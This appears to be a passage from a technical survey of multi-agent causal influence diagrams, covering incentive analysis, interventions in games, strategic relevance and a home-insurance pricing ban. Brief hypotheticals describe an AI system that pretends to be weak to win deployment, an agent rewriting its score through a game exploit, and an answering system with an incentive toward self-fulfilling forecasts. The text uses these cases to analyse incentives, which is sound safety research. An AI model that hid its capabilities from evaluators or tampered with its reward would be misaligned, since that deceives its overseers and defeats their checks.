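| 2 | 0.8 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 18 |

The two models have the same expected payoffs. In both, a platform that switches from neutral to polarising content gains 3 clicks whatever the other platform does. Polarising is therefore a dominant action, and in the only Nash equilibrium both platforms polarise and the user becomes extreme 80% of the time.

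Only model A gives the platforms an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Suppose one platform's policy is fixed at polarising, and the other platform also polarises and expects 18 clicks. If the second platform's posts stayed the same but the user's opinion responded as though they were neutral, the chance of an extreme user would drop to 0.5. The platform's expected clicks would then fall to 10 + 10 × 0.5 = 15 in model A but stay at 18 in model B. Both models' diagrams have edges from posts to opinion, but the edges to clicks come from opinion in model A and from posts in model B, where no edge leaves opinion.

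The platforms behave identically in the two models, but the models' predictions can differ once someone changes the situation. Suppose a regulator finds a way to keep the user moderate, and both platforms know this. In model A, each platform now gets 10 clicks whatever it posts, so both are indifferent, and even a slight disadvantage to posting polarising content would make them stop. In model B, both platforms still polarise exactly as before.

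Or suppose both platforms are already polarising, and one discovers that it can also influence the user with a stream of alarming notifications. These reduce its clicks by 1 and raise the chance of an extreme opinion from 0.8 to 1. The platform's payoff rises from 18 to 19 in model A and falls from 18 to 17 in model B, so it would send the notifications only in model A. A designer who knows only the numbers 12, 15 and 18 can predict neither reaction.

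Game theorists still have good reason to treat A and B as the same game. Hammond and colleagues call an influence diagram and a game tree equivalent if the agents' policies in one match those in the other and matching policies give every agent the same expected payoff. They prove that this equivalence preserves Nash equilibria. Someone who only wants to know how the platforms will play the game as it stands loses nothing by leaving out the user's opinion. Graphical games and action-graph games also leave it out, whether there are two platforms or thousands. An analyst can write a new payoff table after an intervention and solve that (a later section discusses this option), but the old table does not determine whether the new entries should be 10, 10, 10 or 12, 15, 18.

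### When the arrows record only correlations

Adding the user's opinion to the model does not help if the arrows around it are only statistical, as they may be in an ordinary MAID. Hammond and colleagues place MAIDs between the first two levels of Pearl's hierarchy of causal models, whose levels are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Decisions in a MAID act like interventions, so the diagram correctly predicts the effects of changing a policy, but not necessarily the effects of changing anything else.

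Adding the length of the user's session to model A shows the damage. Extreme users have long sessions and moderate users have short ones, and a long session gives each platform 20 clicks instead of 10. In another model, C, polarising posts lengthen the session directly. The session is long with probability 0.2 + 0.3k, and a long session produces the extra clicks and makes the user extreme.

In both models, the session is long exactly when the user is extreme, whatever policies the platforms adopt. A MAID with the chain posts → opinion → session → clicks therefore reproduces every frequency in model A and model C. An analyst who reads its arrows causally would predict that holding the user's opinion moderate cuts each platform's clicks to 10. This is right for model A, but in model C the clicks would stay at 18 because opinion comes last and affects nothing. The graph test would flag an instrumental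 control incentive on opinion that does not exist in model C.

*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; first published in 1994) describes two ways ordinary one-agent diagrams go wrong. One is that they can lack an arrow from a decision to something it affects. For example, a gambler who bets on a fair coin wins half the time whichever side they pick, so a diagram that omits the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though the opposite bet would have turned each loss into a win.

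The other problem is superfluous arrows. In their simplified health example, smoking and genotype affect lung cancer, while diet and genotype affect cardiovascular health. If the modeller leaves out genotype, the diagram needs arrows from lung cancer and smoking to cardiovascular health, although neither affects it. Lung cancer needs an arrow because it is evidence of a bad genotype, and smoking needs one because that evidence is weaker in a smoker than in someone who never smoked.

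Heckerman and Shachter's remedy is a condition weaker than full causality. Confusingly, they also call diagrams that meet it causal influence diagrams. If two choices by the decision-maker give a variable's parents the same values, they must also give the variable the same value. This forces the modeller to draw the arrow from the bet to winning. The condition does not remove the extra arrows in the health example, and it does not constrain variables that the decision cannot affect.

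In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues use two pairs of diagrams to show that the weaker condition leads to wrong conclusions about incentives. The two diagrams in each pair both meet this condition and give the same joint probabilities under every policy.

If a decision fixes a variable X exactly and X affects utility, two diagrams can give the same probabilities even though only one has an edge from X to utility. In the other, a modeller can compute utility from the decision instead. X has value of control and an instrumental control incentive, but the diagram without the edge shows neither.

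The other pair differs in the direction of an arrow upstream of the decision. For example, a kitchen robot might read a printed ticket and earn a reward for cooking what is on it. The customer's order determines the ticket, so a different order would lead to a different dish. A diagram with the arrow running from ticket to order fits the same data, but in that diagram changing the order changes nothing else. The order therefore appears to have no response incentive or value of control.

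Heckerman (2013) argues in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* that the weaker condition lets people reason about causes locally, because they may not need a causal explanation for every dependency to make a decision. That seems right for someone choosing a treatment, but it doesn't carry over to an analyst of incentives, who asks about changes to variables the agent cannot set.

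Heckerman and Shachter's approach can also close the gap. They prove that if the modeller adds, for every variable that has children, a decision that can set the variable to any value or leave it alone, then all the arrows in a suitably minimal diagram are causal. This takes extra work, but it has the benefit of making the modeller specify what each intervention consists of. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), Heckerman and Shachter criticised Pearl's interventions for being unclear on this point, and asked what it would mean to intervene on a person's sex. The same problem arises for the grade predictor, because saying that it has a response incentive on race assumes that changing an applicant's race has a definite meaning.

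### What interventions need and what counterfactuals need

A causal game is enough to predict the effects of interventions, but answering counterfactual questions requires a structural causal game. In a structural causal game, once the agents choose their policies, each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its own exogenous ("noise") variable.

The calculation for the two platforms did not need such functions, even though the definition of an instrumental control incentive is counterfactual. They were unnecessary because the posts had no other effect that influenced both opinion and clicks. If the posts did have such an effect, probabilities alone might not be enough.

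Suppose a recommender chooses between two posts. Whichever it shows, half of its users end up cheerful and half gloomy. Cheerful users form a hopeful opinion and gloomy users a bleak one. Users click when their mood and opinion agree, which they always do. Two sets of functions fit these facts:

- the posts have no effect on anyone's mood;
- each post cheers up exactly the users whom the other post depresses.

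No experiment that shows each user a single post can distinguish posts that don't affect users' moods from posts that reverse them. Suppose that only a user's opinion responded as though the recommender had shown the other post. Nothing changes if posts don't affect mood, but if they reverse it, every user's opinion clashes with their mood and clicks drop to zero. So the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion only in the second case, although the causal arrows and all the probabilities could be the same in both.

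Heckerman and Shachter show how much a modeller must add to specify such functions. To make lung cancer a deterministic function of smoking, the modeller adds a "mapping variable" with four states, for people who would get cancer in either case, in neither case, only if they smoked, or only if they did not. If a variable has r values, and its parents that are open to influence have q combinations of values, its mapping variable needs rᵠ states. A yes-or-no variable with three such yes-or-no parents needs 2⁸ = 256. Their 1995 paper, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, calls a model with these variables built in "canonical form". Canonical form requires mapping variables only downstream of decisions, but Everitt and colleagues point out that response incentives need counterfactuals upstream as well.

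The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2002 that modellers who use deterministic functions must specify relationships they may know nothing about, and that their arbitrary choices can change the answer. The example of the two posts supports his objection. It applies less to the graph tests, which need no functions, than to any claim that a particular system has a particular incentive.

Games add a complication because, if an agent randomises, infinitely many functions of its noise variable produce the same action probabilities, and game theory gives no reason to prefer one. Hammond and colleagues adopt the convention that an agent's randomisation is independent across the decision rules it might use and across the situations it might observe. An analyst who learns how the randomisation turned out after one observation therefore learns nothing about how it would have turned out after another.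 They recommend the plain causal game to anyone who does not need counterfactuals or path-specific effects, because it requires less knowledge.

### Whether anyone knows the graph

Even a plain causal game needs a correct graph. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write that modellers often assume a graph without much justification, and that mistakes in it can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis.

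Watching a system is often not enough to find its causal graph. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) places a red and a blue agent in a corridor, where they always step in the same direction at the same moment. One is imitating the other, but an analyst who starts out thinking each equally likely to be the imitator will still think so after any number of observations. To learn which one is imitating, the analyst has to move one agent and see whether the other follows.

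Methods exist for learning causal graphs from data, but they are less developed for games. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm for discovering which parts of a system are agents, based on the idea that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues listed causal discovery for games as future work.

The usual reply is that designers don't have to discover the causal structure of a system they built. Everitt and colleagues concede that the causal relationships must be known, but say that these often follow directly from design choices about the agent and its objective. The reply is most convincing for a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which Everitt and colleagues analysed in 2019. A question-answering system earns a reward for correct answers, and people act on what it tells them. The diagram contains the path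 answer → state of the world → reward, so the system may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors.

Armstrong's fix is to toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is fixed at zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later scores it against the truth. On heads no arrow runs into the reward, and on tails none runs from the answer to the world, so the path is never complete. The designers can be confident of this because their procedure removes the arrows, as long as nobody reads the answers on tails.

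The reply is much weaker for the two platforms. Their engineers know what the software observes and what it earns, but the arrow that separates model A from model B runs from a user's opinion to the user's clicks, and it represents a fact about people that no one designed. Vonk and colleagues note that a causal model does not depend on the agent's preferences and can be reused in similar settings. A finding about users would therefore still hold if the platforms' objectives changed, but someone would have to establish it first.

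The reply also fails for outsiders such as regulators and competing platforms. A designer can look up the objective of a system it is training, but outsiders cannot inspect it and may have to guess. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues discuss a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where men got in at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both take account of an applicant's choice of department. One does it to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other does it to skew the intake by gender. The path from gender through department to admission is the same in both, but the universities have different aims.

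Equally well-informed people may still draw different graphs. Heckerman and Shachter accept this and treat causal claims as belonging to a particular decision-maker. One person may believe that smoking causes lung cancer, and another that a gene causes both the cancer and the pleasure of smoking. In their view, both are "correct" as long as they act consistently with their beliefs. This standard is reasonable for advising someone on their own decision but poor for a safety audit, because Models A and B make incompatible predictions about what the platforms will do once a regulator steps in, and at most one of them is right.

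Some disagreements about arrows arise because the variables are poorly defined. Heckerman and Shachter recommend asking whether a clairvoyant could say what value each variable takes. "Cardiovascular status" fails this test, since it might mean average blood pressure over a week or the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain. The average diameter of the coronary arteries, measured a year from now, passes. "The user's opinion" also fails. If one analyst measures it by survey answers and another by voting, they could draw different arrows without contradicting each other. Analysts who learn a graph from data also have to make such choices. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that decisions about scaling, missing data and which variables to exclude can all affect the resulting graph.

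Analysts can still use the incentive tests when they disagree about a fair number of the facts. Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible graphs, since it is so simple. Often a single graph is enough. If the analysts agree on what the agent observes, and the doubtful arrows create no cycle, they can draw all of those arrows at once. Every model that fits one of the smaller graphs also fits the combined one, with some arrows having no effect, so an incentive that the combined graph rules out is absent from all those models. However, the combined graph produces more false alarms. For the two platforms, it flags an incentive on opinion, so the analysts know to test whether changing users' opinions without changing their posts affects the number of clicks.

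None of this protects against an arrow that nobody thought of. The 2019 paper mentions that a player of Super Mario World can make the game run arbitrary code by entering the right sequence of moves. An agent trained on the game could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its score. No reasonable diagram of the game would have included an arrow from the controller to the program that computes the score, and the game's developers did not know it was there.

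## Information edges and what each agent needs to know about the others

Information edges, which point into decisions, are usually easier to get right than edges between facts about the world, because engineers choose which inputs a system receives. Leaving out an information edge is a strong assumption, because a decision can depend only on its parents. In the job market example, the firm can treat graduates differently from other applicants, but it cannot treat hard-working graduates differently from lazy ones under any policy.

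### Observation in trees and tables

A game tree imposes the same restriction through information sets. An information set is a group of points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart, so the player must follow the same rule at all of them. In the job-market tree, the firm decides at four points, one for each combination of temperament and education. These points form two information sets, one for graduates and one for everyone else. Koller and Milch give a procedure for turning a MAID into a tree. In the resulting tree, two points for the same decision share an information set exactly when the decision's parents have the same values at both.

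The conversion preserves every player's expected payoff, so either form can be used to find equilibria, but the tree is harder to read. Hammond, Fox and colleagues point out in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) that a reader of the tree has to compare the payoffs at its end points to see that the firm does not care about education for its own sake. The diagram shows this directly, because it has no arrow from D1 to U2.

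Basic graphical games and action-graph games do not represent observation, because all players move at once and see nothing beforehand. The job market fits this form only if each "action" is a complete policy. The worker then has four actions (go to university or not, for each temperament) and the firm has four (offer a job or not, for each level of education). A table of expected payoffs with 16 cells is enough to find the equilibria. If the firm could also see temperament, a MAID would need only one extra arrow, but the table would grow to 64 cells because the firm would have 16 policies.

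Two questions about incentives rely on changes of this kind. To ask what an agent would gain by knowing something, an analyst adds an information edge. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone without a degree, which is one of the equilibria of the original game. The firm's expected payoff is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. With an arrow from T to D2, it could hire only the hard workers and get 1.5, so seeing temperament is worth 1 to it. Workers would still have no reason to go to university. (In other games, the other players' reactions can make extra information harmful to its holder, as a later section explains.)

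A designer or regulator deletes an edge to limit what a system can act on. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed to ban home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Hammond and colleagues model the ban by removing the arrow from the customer's current insurer to each firm's price. The insurers still know who their customers are, but their prices can no longer depend on that information. An information edge stands for what a decision may depend on, which can be less than what the decision-maker knows.

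### When one decision relies on another

Seeing what someone did is different from knowing the rule they followed. Koller and Milch illustrate this with two neighbours. Alice considers poisoning Bob's tree to get an ocean view. Bob cannot see the poisoning, but he can see whether the tree looks sick and then call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree, because his response affects whether it dies. Bob does not need to know Alice's rule, because he can see the tree's condition, and how it got that way does not affect its chance of surviving.

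In Koller and Milch's terms, Bob's decision is strategically relevant to Alice's, but not vice versa. A decision D′ is strategically relevant to a decision D if changing only the rule at D′ can make a rule for D that was best no longer best. Later versions disregard cases in which the rule for D is not best only in situations that had zero probability before the change.

The graph test for strategic relevance has three steps:

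1. Give D′ an extra parent that represents the decision rule used there.
2. Treat D and all of its parents as observed.
3. Check whether these observations d-separate the extra parent from the utility variables that belong to D's owner and lie downstream of D.

If they do not, the graph admits strategic relevance. The test resembles the one for value of information, except that the agent might want to learn another decision's rule. Koller and Milch proved the test sound and complete in the same sense as the incentive tests.

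In the job market, each decision is relevant to the other. For the firm's decision, the test starts from a new parent of D1 and treats D1 and D2 as observed. The route new parent → D1 ← T → U2 is open because D1 is an observed collider. The firm needs to know the worker's policy because what a degree reveals depends on who gets one. If all hard workers and no lazy ones go to university, an applicant without a degree must be lazy, and the firm should reject them. If nobody goes, such an applicant is hard-working with probability 0.5. The firm should then make an offer, which yields 0.5 on average, compared with −0.5 for a rejection. For the worker's decision, the route from a new parent of D2 through D2 to U1 is open because workers do not see the firm's decision in advance.

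A relevance graph collects these results. Its nodes are the decisions, and an arrow runs from D′ to D if D′ is relevant to D (some papers draw the arrows the other way round). The job market's relevance graph is a cycle with two arrows. Alice and Bob's graph has no cycle, even after adding Alice's later decision whether to build a patio, so an analyst can settle Bob's rule first, then the patio, then the poisoning.

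### Agents that forget

Relevance graphs also help to determine whether a game has an equilibrium. Nash's theorem assumes that players can randomise over complete plans, but a policy in a MAID randomises separately at each decision. A MAID may therefore not have an equilibrium in these policies when an agent's later decisions do not observe its earlier ones.

For example, suppose a program runs as two copies that cannot communicate. Each copy picks the left or the right door. The program wins if both copies pick the same door and a guard is at the other. Otherwise the guard wins. Whatever the guard's probabilities, the program does best if both copies pick, with certainty, a door that the guard covers at most half of the time. But then the guard should always stand at that door, and the copies should switch to the other. This game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in the MAID's sense, though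 it would have one if both copies could see the same coin toss.

Each copy's best choice depends on the other's rule, so the program's own two decisions form a cycle in the relevance graph. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph, restricted to that agent's decisions, has no cycle. This condition is weaker than perfect recall, which requires an agent to remember all of its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. If every agent in a MAID has sufficient recall, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The worker and the firm in the job market each make only one decision, so both have sufficient recall even though their decisions form a cycle with each other.

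### Solving a game in parts

A small change to the job market example removes the cycle in which each agent needs to know the other's decision rule. Hammond and colleagues suppose that the firm is hiring for a job where a university education matters and temperament does not. An arrow from D1 to U2 then replaces the arrow from T to U2. The firm sees D1, which now blocks every route from the worker's rule to the firm's payoff, so the firm no longer needs to know the worker's rule, though the worker still needs to know the firm's.

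Parts of this game can now be solved separately. Hammond and colleagues define a subdiagram as a part of the graph that meets two conditions. It contains every variable whose table or decision rule is relevant to a decision inside it, and every variable on a directed path between two of its members. The new job market has three proper subdiagrams, meaning ones smaller than the whole graph:

- the firm's decision and the firm's payoff;
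- the same two variables and the worker's payoff;
- everything except temperament.

A subdiagram becomes a subgame once the analyst fixes the values of the variables outside it. For instance, the smallest subdiagram gives one subgame for applicants with a degree and another for those without.

The game tree has no proper subgame. A subgame must include everything that follows its starting point, and it cannot include only part of an information set. The firm's information set for graduates contains one point on the hard-working side of the tree and one on the lazy side, so only the whole tree can include both. These points are still grouped together because the firm can't see temperament, even though temperament no longer matters to the firm.

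The difference affects which equilibria an analyst can reject as implausible. Suppose the firm now gains 3 from hiring a graduate, loses 2 from hiring anyone else, and loses 1 from rejecting a graduate, while the worker's payoffs stay as they were. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm hires graduates and everyone goes to university. In another, the firm rejects all applicants and nobody goes to university. A degree would then lower a worker's payoff by 1 or 2 without getting them hired, and the firm loses nothing by planning to reject graduates because it never meets one. But the plan is an empty threat, because a firm that did meet a graduate would get 3 by hiring them and −1 by rejecting them.

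Game theorists exclude empty threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The tree's only subgame is the whole game, so the bad equilibrium is subgame perfect there. The MAID also has a subgame for applicants with a degree, and the bad equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium in that subgame. Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of a MAID is also subgame perfect in the equivalent tree, but this example shows that the tree can have subgame perfect equilibria that the MAID does not.

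A stricter standard, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, can rule out the threat in the tree. Such an equilibrium must be the limit of equilibria in which every player makes occasional mistakes. A few workers would then go to university by accident, and the firm's best response would be to hire them. Hammond and colleagues prove that the same equilibria meet this standard in MAIDs and trees, so MAIDs don't rule out behaviour that trees can't. MAIDs do show more of the parts of a game that can be solved separately, which lets subgame perfection, the simpler standard, rule out more threats.

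The second advantage can save a great deal of computation. Koller and Milch's algorithm groups decisions that rely on one another, directly or through other decisions, and solves the groups one at a time, starting with those that rely on no other group. They tested it on their road example, in which each landowner sees what the neighbours to the north have built. An owner's decision relies on the one across the road and the one directly to the south, but not on the one to the north, because the owner can see that plot. As a result, no group contains more than two decisions. With 34 owners and three types of building, the game tree would have 3⁶⁸ end points, roughly 3 followed by 32 zeros. In 2001, the algorithm solved this game in about an hour and 21 minutes.

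The method doesn't help when all the decisions belong to one cycle, as in the original job market. Koller and Milch left open whether an algorithm could exploit the structure inside such a group.

### Hiding and revealing information

Changing what one agent sees can change which policies that agent needs to consider. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, deleting the arrow from D1 to D2 in the original job market example hides the worker's education from the firm. The firm then no longer needs to consider the worker's policy, which mattered before because observing D1, a collider, linked that policy to the worker's temperament.

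With the original payoffs, the firm must now treat all applicants alike. If a fraction p of them are hard-working, an offer yields 3p − 2(1 − p) on average and a rejection yields −p, so the firm should hire everyone if p is above one third and nobody if it is below. This calculation does not depend on the workers' policy. Workers should stop going to university, since a degree has a cost and can no longer affect whether they get a job. A designer who meant only to withhold one input from the firm would therefore also change what the workers do.

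The paper calls an intervention "incentive invariant" if it leaves this pattern of dependence unchanged. For any decision rule and any other mechanism (another decision rule or a variable's probability table), the graph must have a route that makes the mechanism relevant to the decision rule after the intervention if and only if it had one before. The individual routes may change.

The definition uses best-response relevance, a broader notion than strategic relevance that Hammond and colleagues introduced for players who only choose a best response to the others' policies. Such a player's rule has to be best only on average, so it may prescribe anything in situations that never arise. This is how the firm's empty threat survived in a Nash equilibrium. The other players' rules can affect which situations arise, so D′ is also relevant to D if its rule can affect the probabilities of what D's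 owner observes. The following table shows whether the worker's rule is relevant to the firm's in each version of the job market.

| Version of the job market | Strategic relevance | Best-response relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes |
| Firm cares about education, not temperament | No | Yes |
| Firm cannot see education | No | No |
| Firm sees temperament as well as education | No | Yes |

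Despite the name, an "incentive invariant" change need not preserve any of the four incentives, and it can transform behaviour, as the last row shows. Showing temperament to the firm counts as incentive invariant because it leaves every best-response dependence in the job market as it was. But the firm should now hire hard workers and reject lazy ones whatever the workers' policy is, and a degree becomes worthless to workers. The firm's best response still depends on the workers' policy only because that policy determines which applicants the firm never meets. Strategic relevance is a better test of whether the firm still has a substantive reason to think about the workers' policy.

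### Games that stop early and players who disagree

Koller and Milch concede that a game tree can be smaller than a naive MAID when some branches end early. Suppose two players alternate for up to twenty turns in total, and the player whose turn it is can end the game. The tree has only 21 end points. In a MAID where each decision observes all the earlier ones, the last decision has 19 parents, so its rule must cover 2¹⁹ = 524,288 cases, even though the player has a decision to make only in the one case where nobody has stopped.

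A modeller can avoid this blow-up by giving each decision a single parent that records whether the game is over. More generally, Hammond and colleagues note that a MAID never needs more space than the equivalent tree if its tables are stored as small trees. Even then, the diagram doesn't show which branches end early. Trees are also more natural when the direction of dependence varies, for example if a coin toss determines which of two players moves first while the other watches.

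A more serious limit for AI safety is that standard MAIDs assume all agents share one correct model of the game and know that they share it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a human evaluator knows how capable an AI system is and wants to deploy it only if it reports its capabilities honestly. The system wants to be deployed, but it wrongly believes that the evaluator sees only its report and does not want to deploy highly capable systems. A highly capable system may therefore pretend to be weak, and the evaluator will reject it for lying. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium in the real game or in the one the system believes it is playing.

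Foxabbott and colleagues' extension gives each agent a probability distribution over possible MAIDs, each of which specifies what every agent believes. They prove that this is equivalent to a form of game tree without shared beliefs, and that Nash equilibria exist under some assumptions. But they argue that such equilibria are often unrealistic when agents misjudge one another. They propose limiting how many layers of beliefs about beliefs the agents consider, and working out best responses from the deepest layer upwards. They also note that the whole structure has no single graph, so an analyst can apply graph tests such as d-separation to each agent's picture of the game but not to all of the pictures at once.

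## Interventions on policies and interventions on events

The effect of a change to a game depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies. If they don't know, they keep their existing policies, and only events downstream of the change can turn out differently. If they do know, they may choose new policies, which can alter events anywhere in the game. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives the example of a supply chain in which one company's production breaks down. The damage to the whole chain depends on which of the other companies know about the breakdown and how they adapt.

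Hammond and colleagues call a change that the agents know about a pre-policy intervention, and a change that comes after they have fixed their policies a post-policy intervention. To compute the effect of a pre-policy intervention, an analyst changes the game and then solves it; for a post-policy intervention, the analyst solves the game first and then changes it. Despite the names, the difference depends on what the agents know, not on when the change happens. A ten-year-old law is a post-policy intervention for a firm that doesn't know about it. Retraining AI agents after a change to their environment is a pre-policy intervention. A later section covers how well the predictions hold in that case.

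Ordinary causal models don't need this distinction because they assume independent mechanisms, meaning that replacing one variable's probability table leaves the others unchanged. If a city repairs its drains, floods become rarer, but it rains as often as before. This assumption doesn't hold for strategic agents. If a government subsidises degrees in the job market example, more lazy workers may go to university, and the firm may then stop treating a degree as evidence of hard work. The subsidy directly affects only the worker's payoff, but it can change both decision rules.

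Vonk and colleagues leave pre-policy interventions out of their paper, saying they have no further implications for practical implementation. That is fair for software, since the same solver can run on the changed game. But pre-policy and post-policy interventions can give very different answers, so an analyst has to know which kind a question is about.

### The mechanised graph

Hammond and colleagues represent the dependence of policies on the rest of the game by extending the diagram into a mechanised graph. For the job market, this takes three steps:

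1. Give each chance and utility variable a new parent that stands for its probability table. This adds three nodes, for the worker's temperament (T) and the two payoffs (U1 and U2).
2. Give each decision a new parent that stands for its decision rule. This adds two nodes, one for the worker's decision about university (D1) and one for the firm's decision about the job offer (D2).
3. Draw arrows into each decision-rule node from the tables and rules that the agent must take into account when choosing that rule.

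No arrows lead into the table nodes, because the game fixes the tables in advance. The two rule nodes can point at each other, so a mechanised graph can contain cycles even though the original diagram cannot.

The modeller must also specify how the agents choose, using a rationality relation for each decision. For each setting of the tables and rules that point into the decision's rule node, the relation lists one or more decision rules that the agent might adopt. Suppose the firm plays a best response and no workers go to university. Every best response then hires applicants without a degree, but it can treat graduates in any way, because there are none. With a function instead of a relation, the modeller would have to pick one of these rules arbitrarily. Rationality relations can also describe imperfect agents, such as one that settles for any rule within a small margin of the best.

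A rational outcome is a set of policies that satisfies all the rationality relations. In the job market, if the rationality relations are best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. A game may have several rational outcomes, so the answer to a causal question is a set of values, one for each outcome. The analyst can then ask what is true in every outcome, report the highest and lowest values, or assign a probability to each outcome.

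### Which arrows the graph needs

The job market's mechanised graph could have up to eight arrows between the new nodes, four into each decision rule. D-separation determines which of them are necessary. The analyst starts without any of the eight and tests each candidate separately. If agents play best responses, a table or rule M matters to the rule for a decision D if at least one of these holds:

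- D and its parents, taken as observed, fail to d-separate M from the utility variables that belong to D's owner and lie downstream of D;
- M is not d-separated from D's parents when nothing is observed.

The first condition is the test for strategic relevance, applied to probability tables as well as decision rules. The second covers effects on how likely each situation is, and together the two conditions test for the broader best-response relevance. Hammond and colleagues prove that the combined test is sound and complete. In the job market example, it keeps six of the eight arrows.

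| Table or rule | Matters to the worker's rule? | Matters to the firm's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Yes, by the second condition only | Yes |
| Worker's payoff | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoff | No | Yes |
| Worker's rule | Not applicable | Yes |
| Firm's rule | Yes | Not applicable |

Workers know their own temperament, so the proportion of lazy people in the population does not affect what any of them should do. The temperament table still matters to the worker's rule in a technical sense, because if there were no lazy workers, every plan for what a lazy worker would do would be equally good.

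The firm doesn't need to know the worker's payoffs if it already knows the worker's decision rule. A tax on degrees can still affect hiring, because the graph has a path from the worker's payoff table through the worker's rule to the firm's rule. An analyst can follow the arrows forward from a change to find every decision rule that may need to be recalculated. In the job market that means both rules, but in a large game it may be only a few.

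### Forced study and a lottery

Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working. Hammond and colleagues list three families of equilibria.

| Equilibria | Worker | Firm's rule for graduates | Firm's rule for non-graduates | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | Never goes to university | Hires with any probability q | Always hires | 5 |
| Some study | Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Always hires | Hires with probability 0.8 | 4 |
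| Everyone studies | Always goes | Always hires | Hires with any probability up to 0.6 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, a hard worker gets 4 either way, because 5 − 1 = 0.8 × 5. One third of the applicants without a degree are hard-working, so the firm expects to lose one third of a point whether it hires them or not. The hard worker and the firm are therefore both willing to randomise.

An outsider who sees that a worker went to university can rule out the equilibria in which nobody studies. That leaves two possible values for the worker's expected payoff. It is 4 if only some workers study, because this worker must then be hard-working, and 3.5 if everyone studies.

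Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. This is a post-policy intervention, so the firm keeps its rule. Studying lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average, taking into account that the worker may be lazy. If the firm's rule is to hire all graduates, the worker expects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. But if the game was in an equilibrium in which nobody studies, the firm hires graduates with probability q, and the worker expects 5q − 1.5. Hammond and colleagues report the two extreme values, −1.5 and 3.5, but every value between them is also possible because q can be anything from 0 to 1.

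If the firm knows that everyone must go to university, its best response is to hire all graduates, and the only answer is 3.5. Any result below 3.5 occurs because the firm has not been told about the requirement.

Hammond and colleagues' example of a pre-policy intervention is a public lottery that sends half the workers to university, regardless of temperament. A degree is then no guide to temperament, so the firm hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the organisers kept the lottery secret, the expected payoff could be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25, depending on which equilibrium the firm's rule came from. The lottery also shows that imposing a policy differs from observing it. No equilibrium of the original game contains this policy, so an outsider who assumed equilibrium play could never observe it, but a government could still impose it.

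A game may have several equilibria, so a designer may want a guarantee that covers them all. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, the designer wants the worker's chance of a job in every equilibrium after a change to be at least as high as it was in any equilibrium before. Making everyone hard-working would achieve this, since the firm would then hire everybody. Leaving the game alone would not, because the chance of a job is only 0.85 in the equilibrium where some workers study. (The paper's figure of 0.9 is the chance for hard workers alone.) Governments can't usually change people's temperaments, as the paper acknowledges, but they can change payoffs through taxes and rewards.

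A further problem arises when an analyst asks a counterfactual question, such as what university would have brought a worker who stayed at home. If the firm would not have known about the change, its actual rule still applies. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, but their own equilibria imply a wider range. If only some workers study, one who stayed at home is lazy with probability two thirds, so university would have left them with about 3.33 on average. If nobody studies, the answer is again 5q − 1.5.

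When the agents would have known about the change, the analyst must decide how much to infer about the counterfactual equilibrium from the actual one. Hammond and colleagues usually recompute every decision rule. They also give an algorithm that keeps any rule the change does not affect, which uses more of the evidence but takes more work.

### A ban on different prices for new and renewing customers

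Hammond and colleagues' main case study is the Financial Conduct Authority's proposed ban on charging new and existing customers different prices for home insurance. Insurers would know about the ban when they set their pricing algorithms, so it is a pre-policy intervention.

The model has two insurers and one customer, and most of its numbers come from the UK market between 2013 and 2018. A policy costs an insurer £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. With probability 72%, the customer is savvy and can switch insurers at a cost of £38. Otherwise the customer is inert and never switches. The insurers can't tell which type the customer is. The first insurer starts with 60% of the market.

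The regulator expected less switching, lower prices for customers who renew, and higher average customer welfare, meaning the value of the policy minus its price and any switching cost. Only the first of these occurs in the model.

| | Before the ban | With the ban | With the ban and free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206 | £288 or £250 | £224 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244 | £288 or £250 | £224 |
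| Average share who switch | 36% | 21.6% | Not given |
| Customer welfare | £52 | £23.12 | £72 |

Switching falls by 14.4 percentage points, but welfare falls by more than half. Hammond and colleagues explain that when many customers are inert and switching is costly, an insurer that must charge everyone the same gains more by exploiting its existing customers than by competing for new ones. Combining the ban with free switching leaves customers better off than they were at the start.

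The model covers only a single year and two insurers with identical costs, and it treats customers as either fully savvy or not savvy at all. Savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving at these prices, so there are multiple equilibria, and the switching figures are averages that give each one equal weight.

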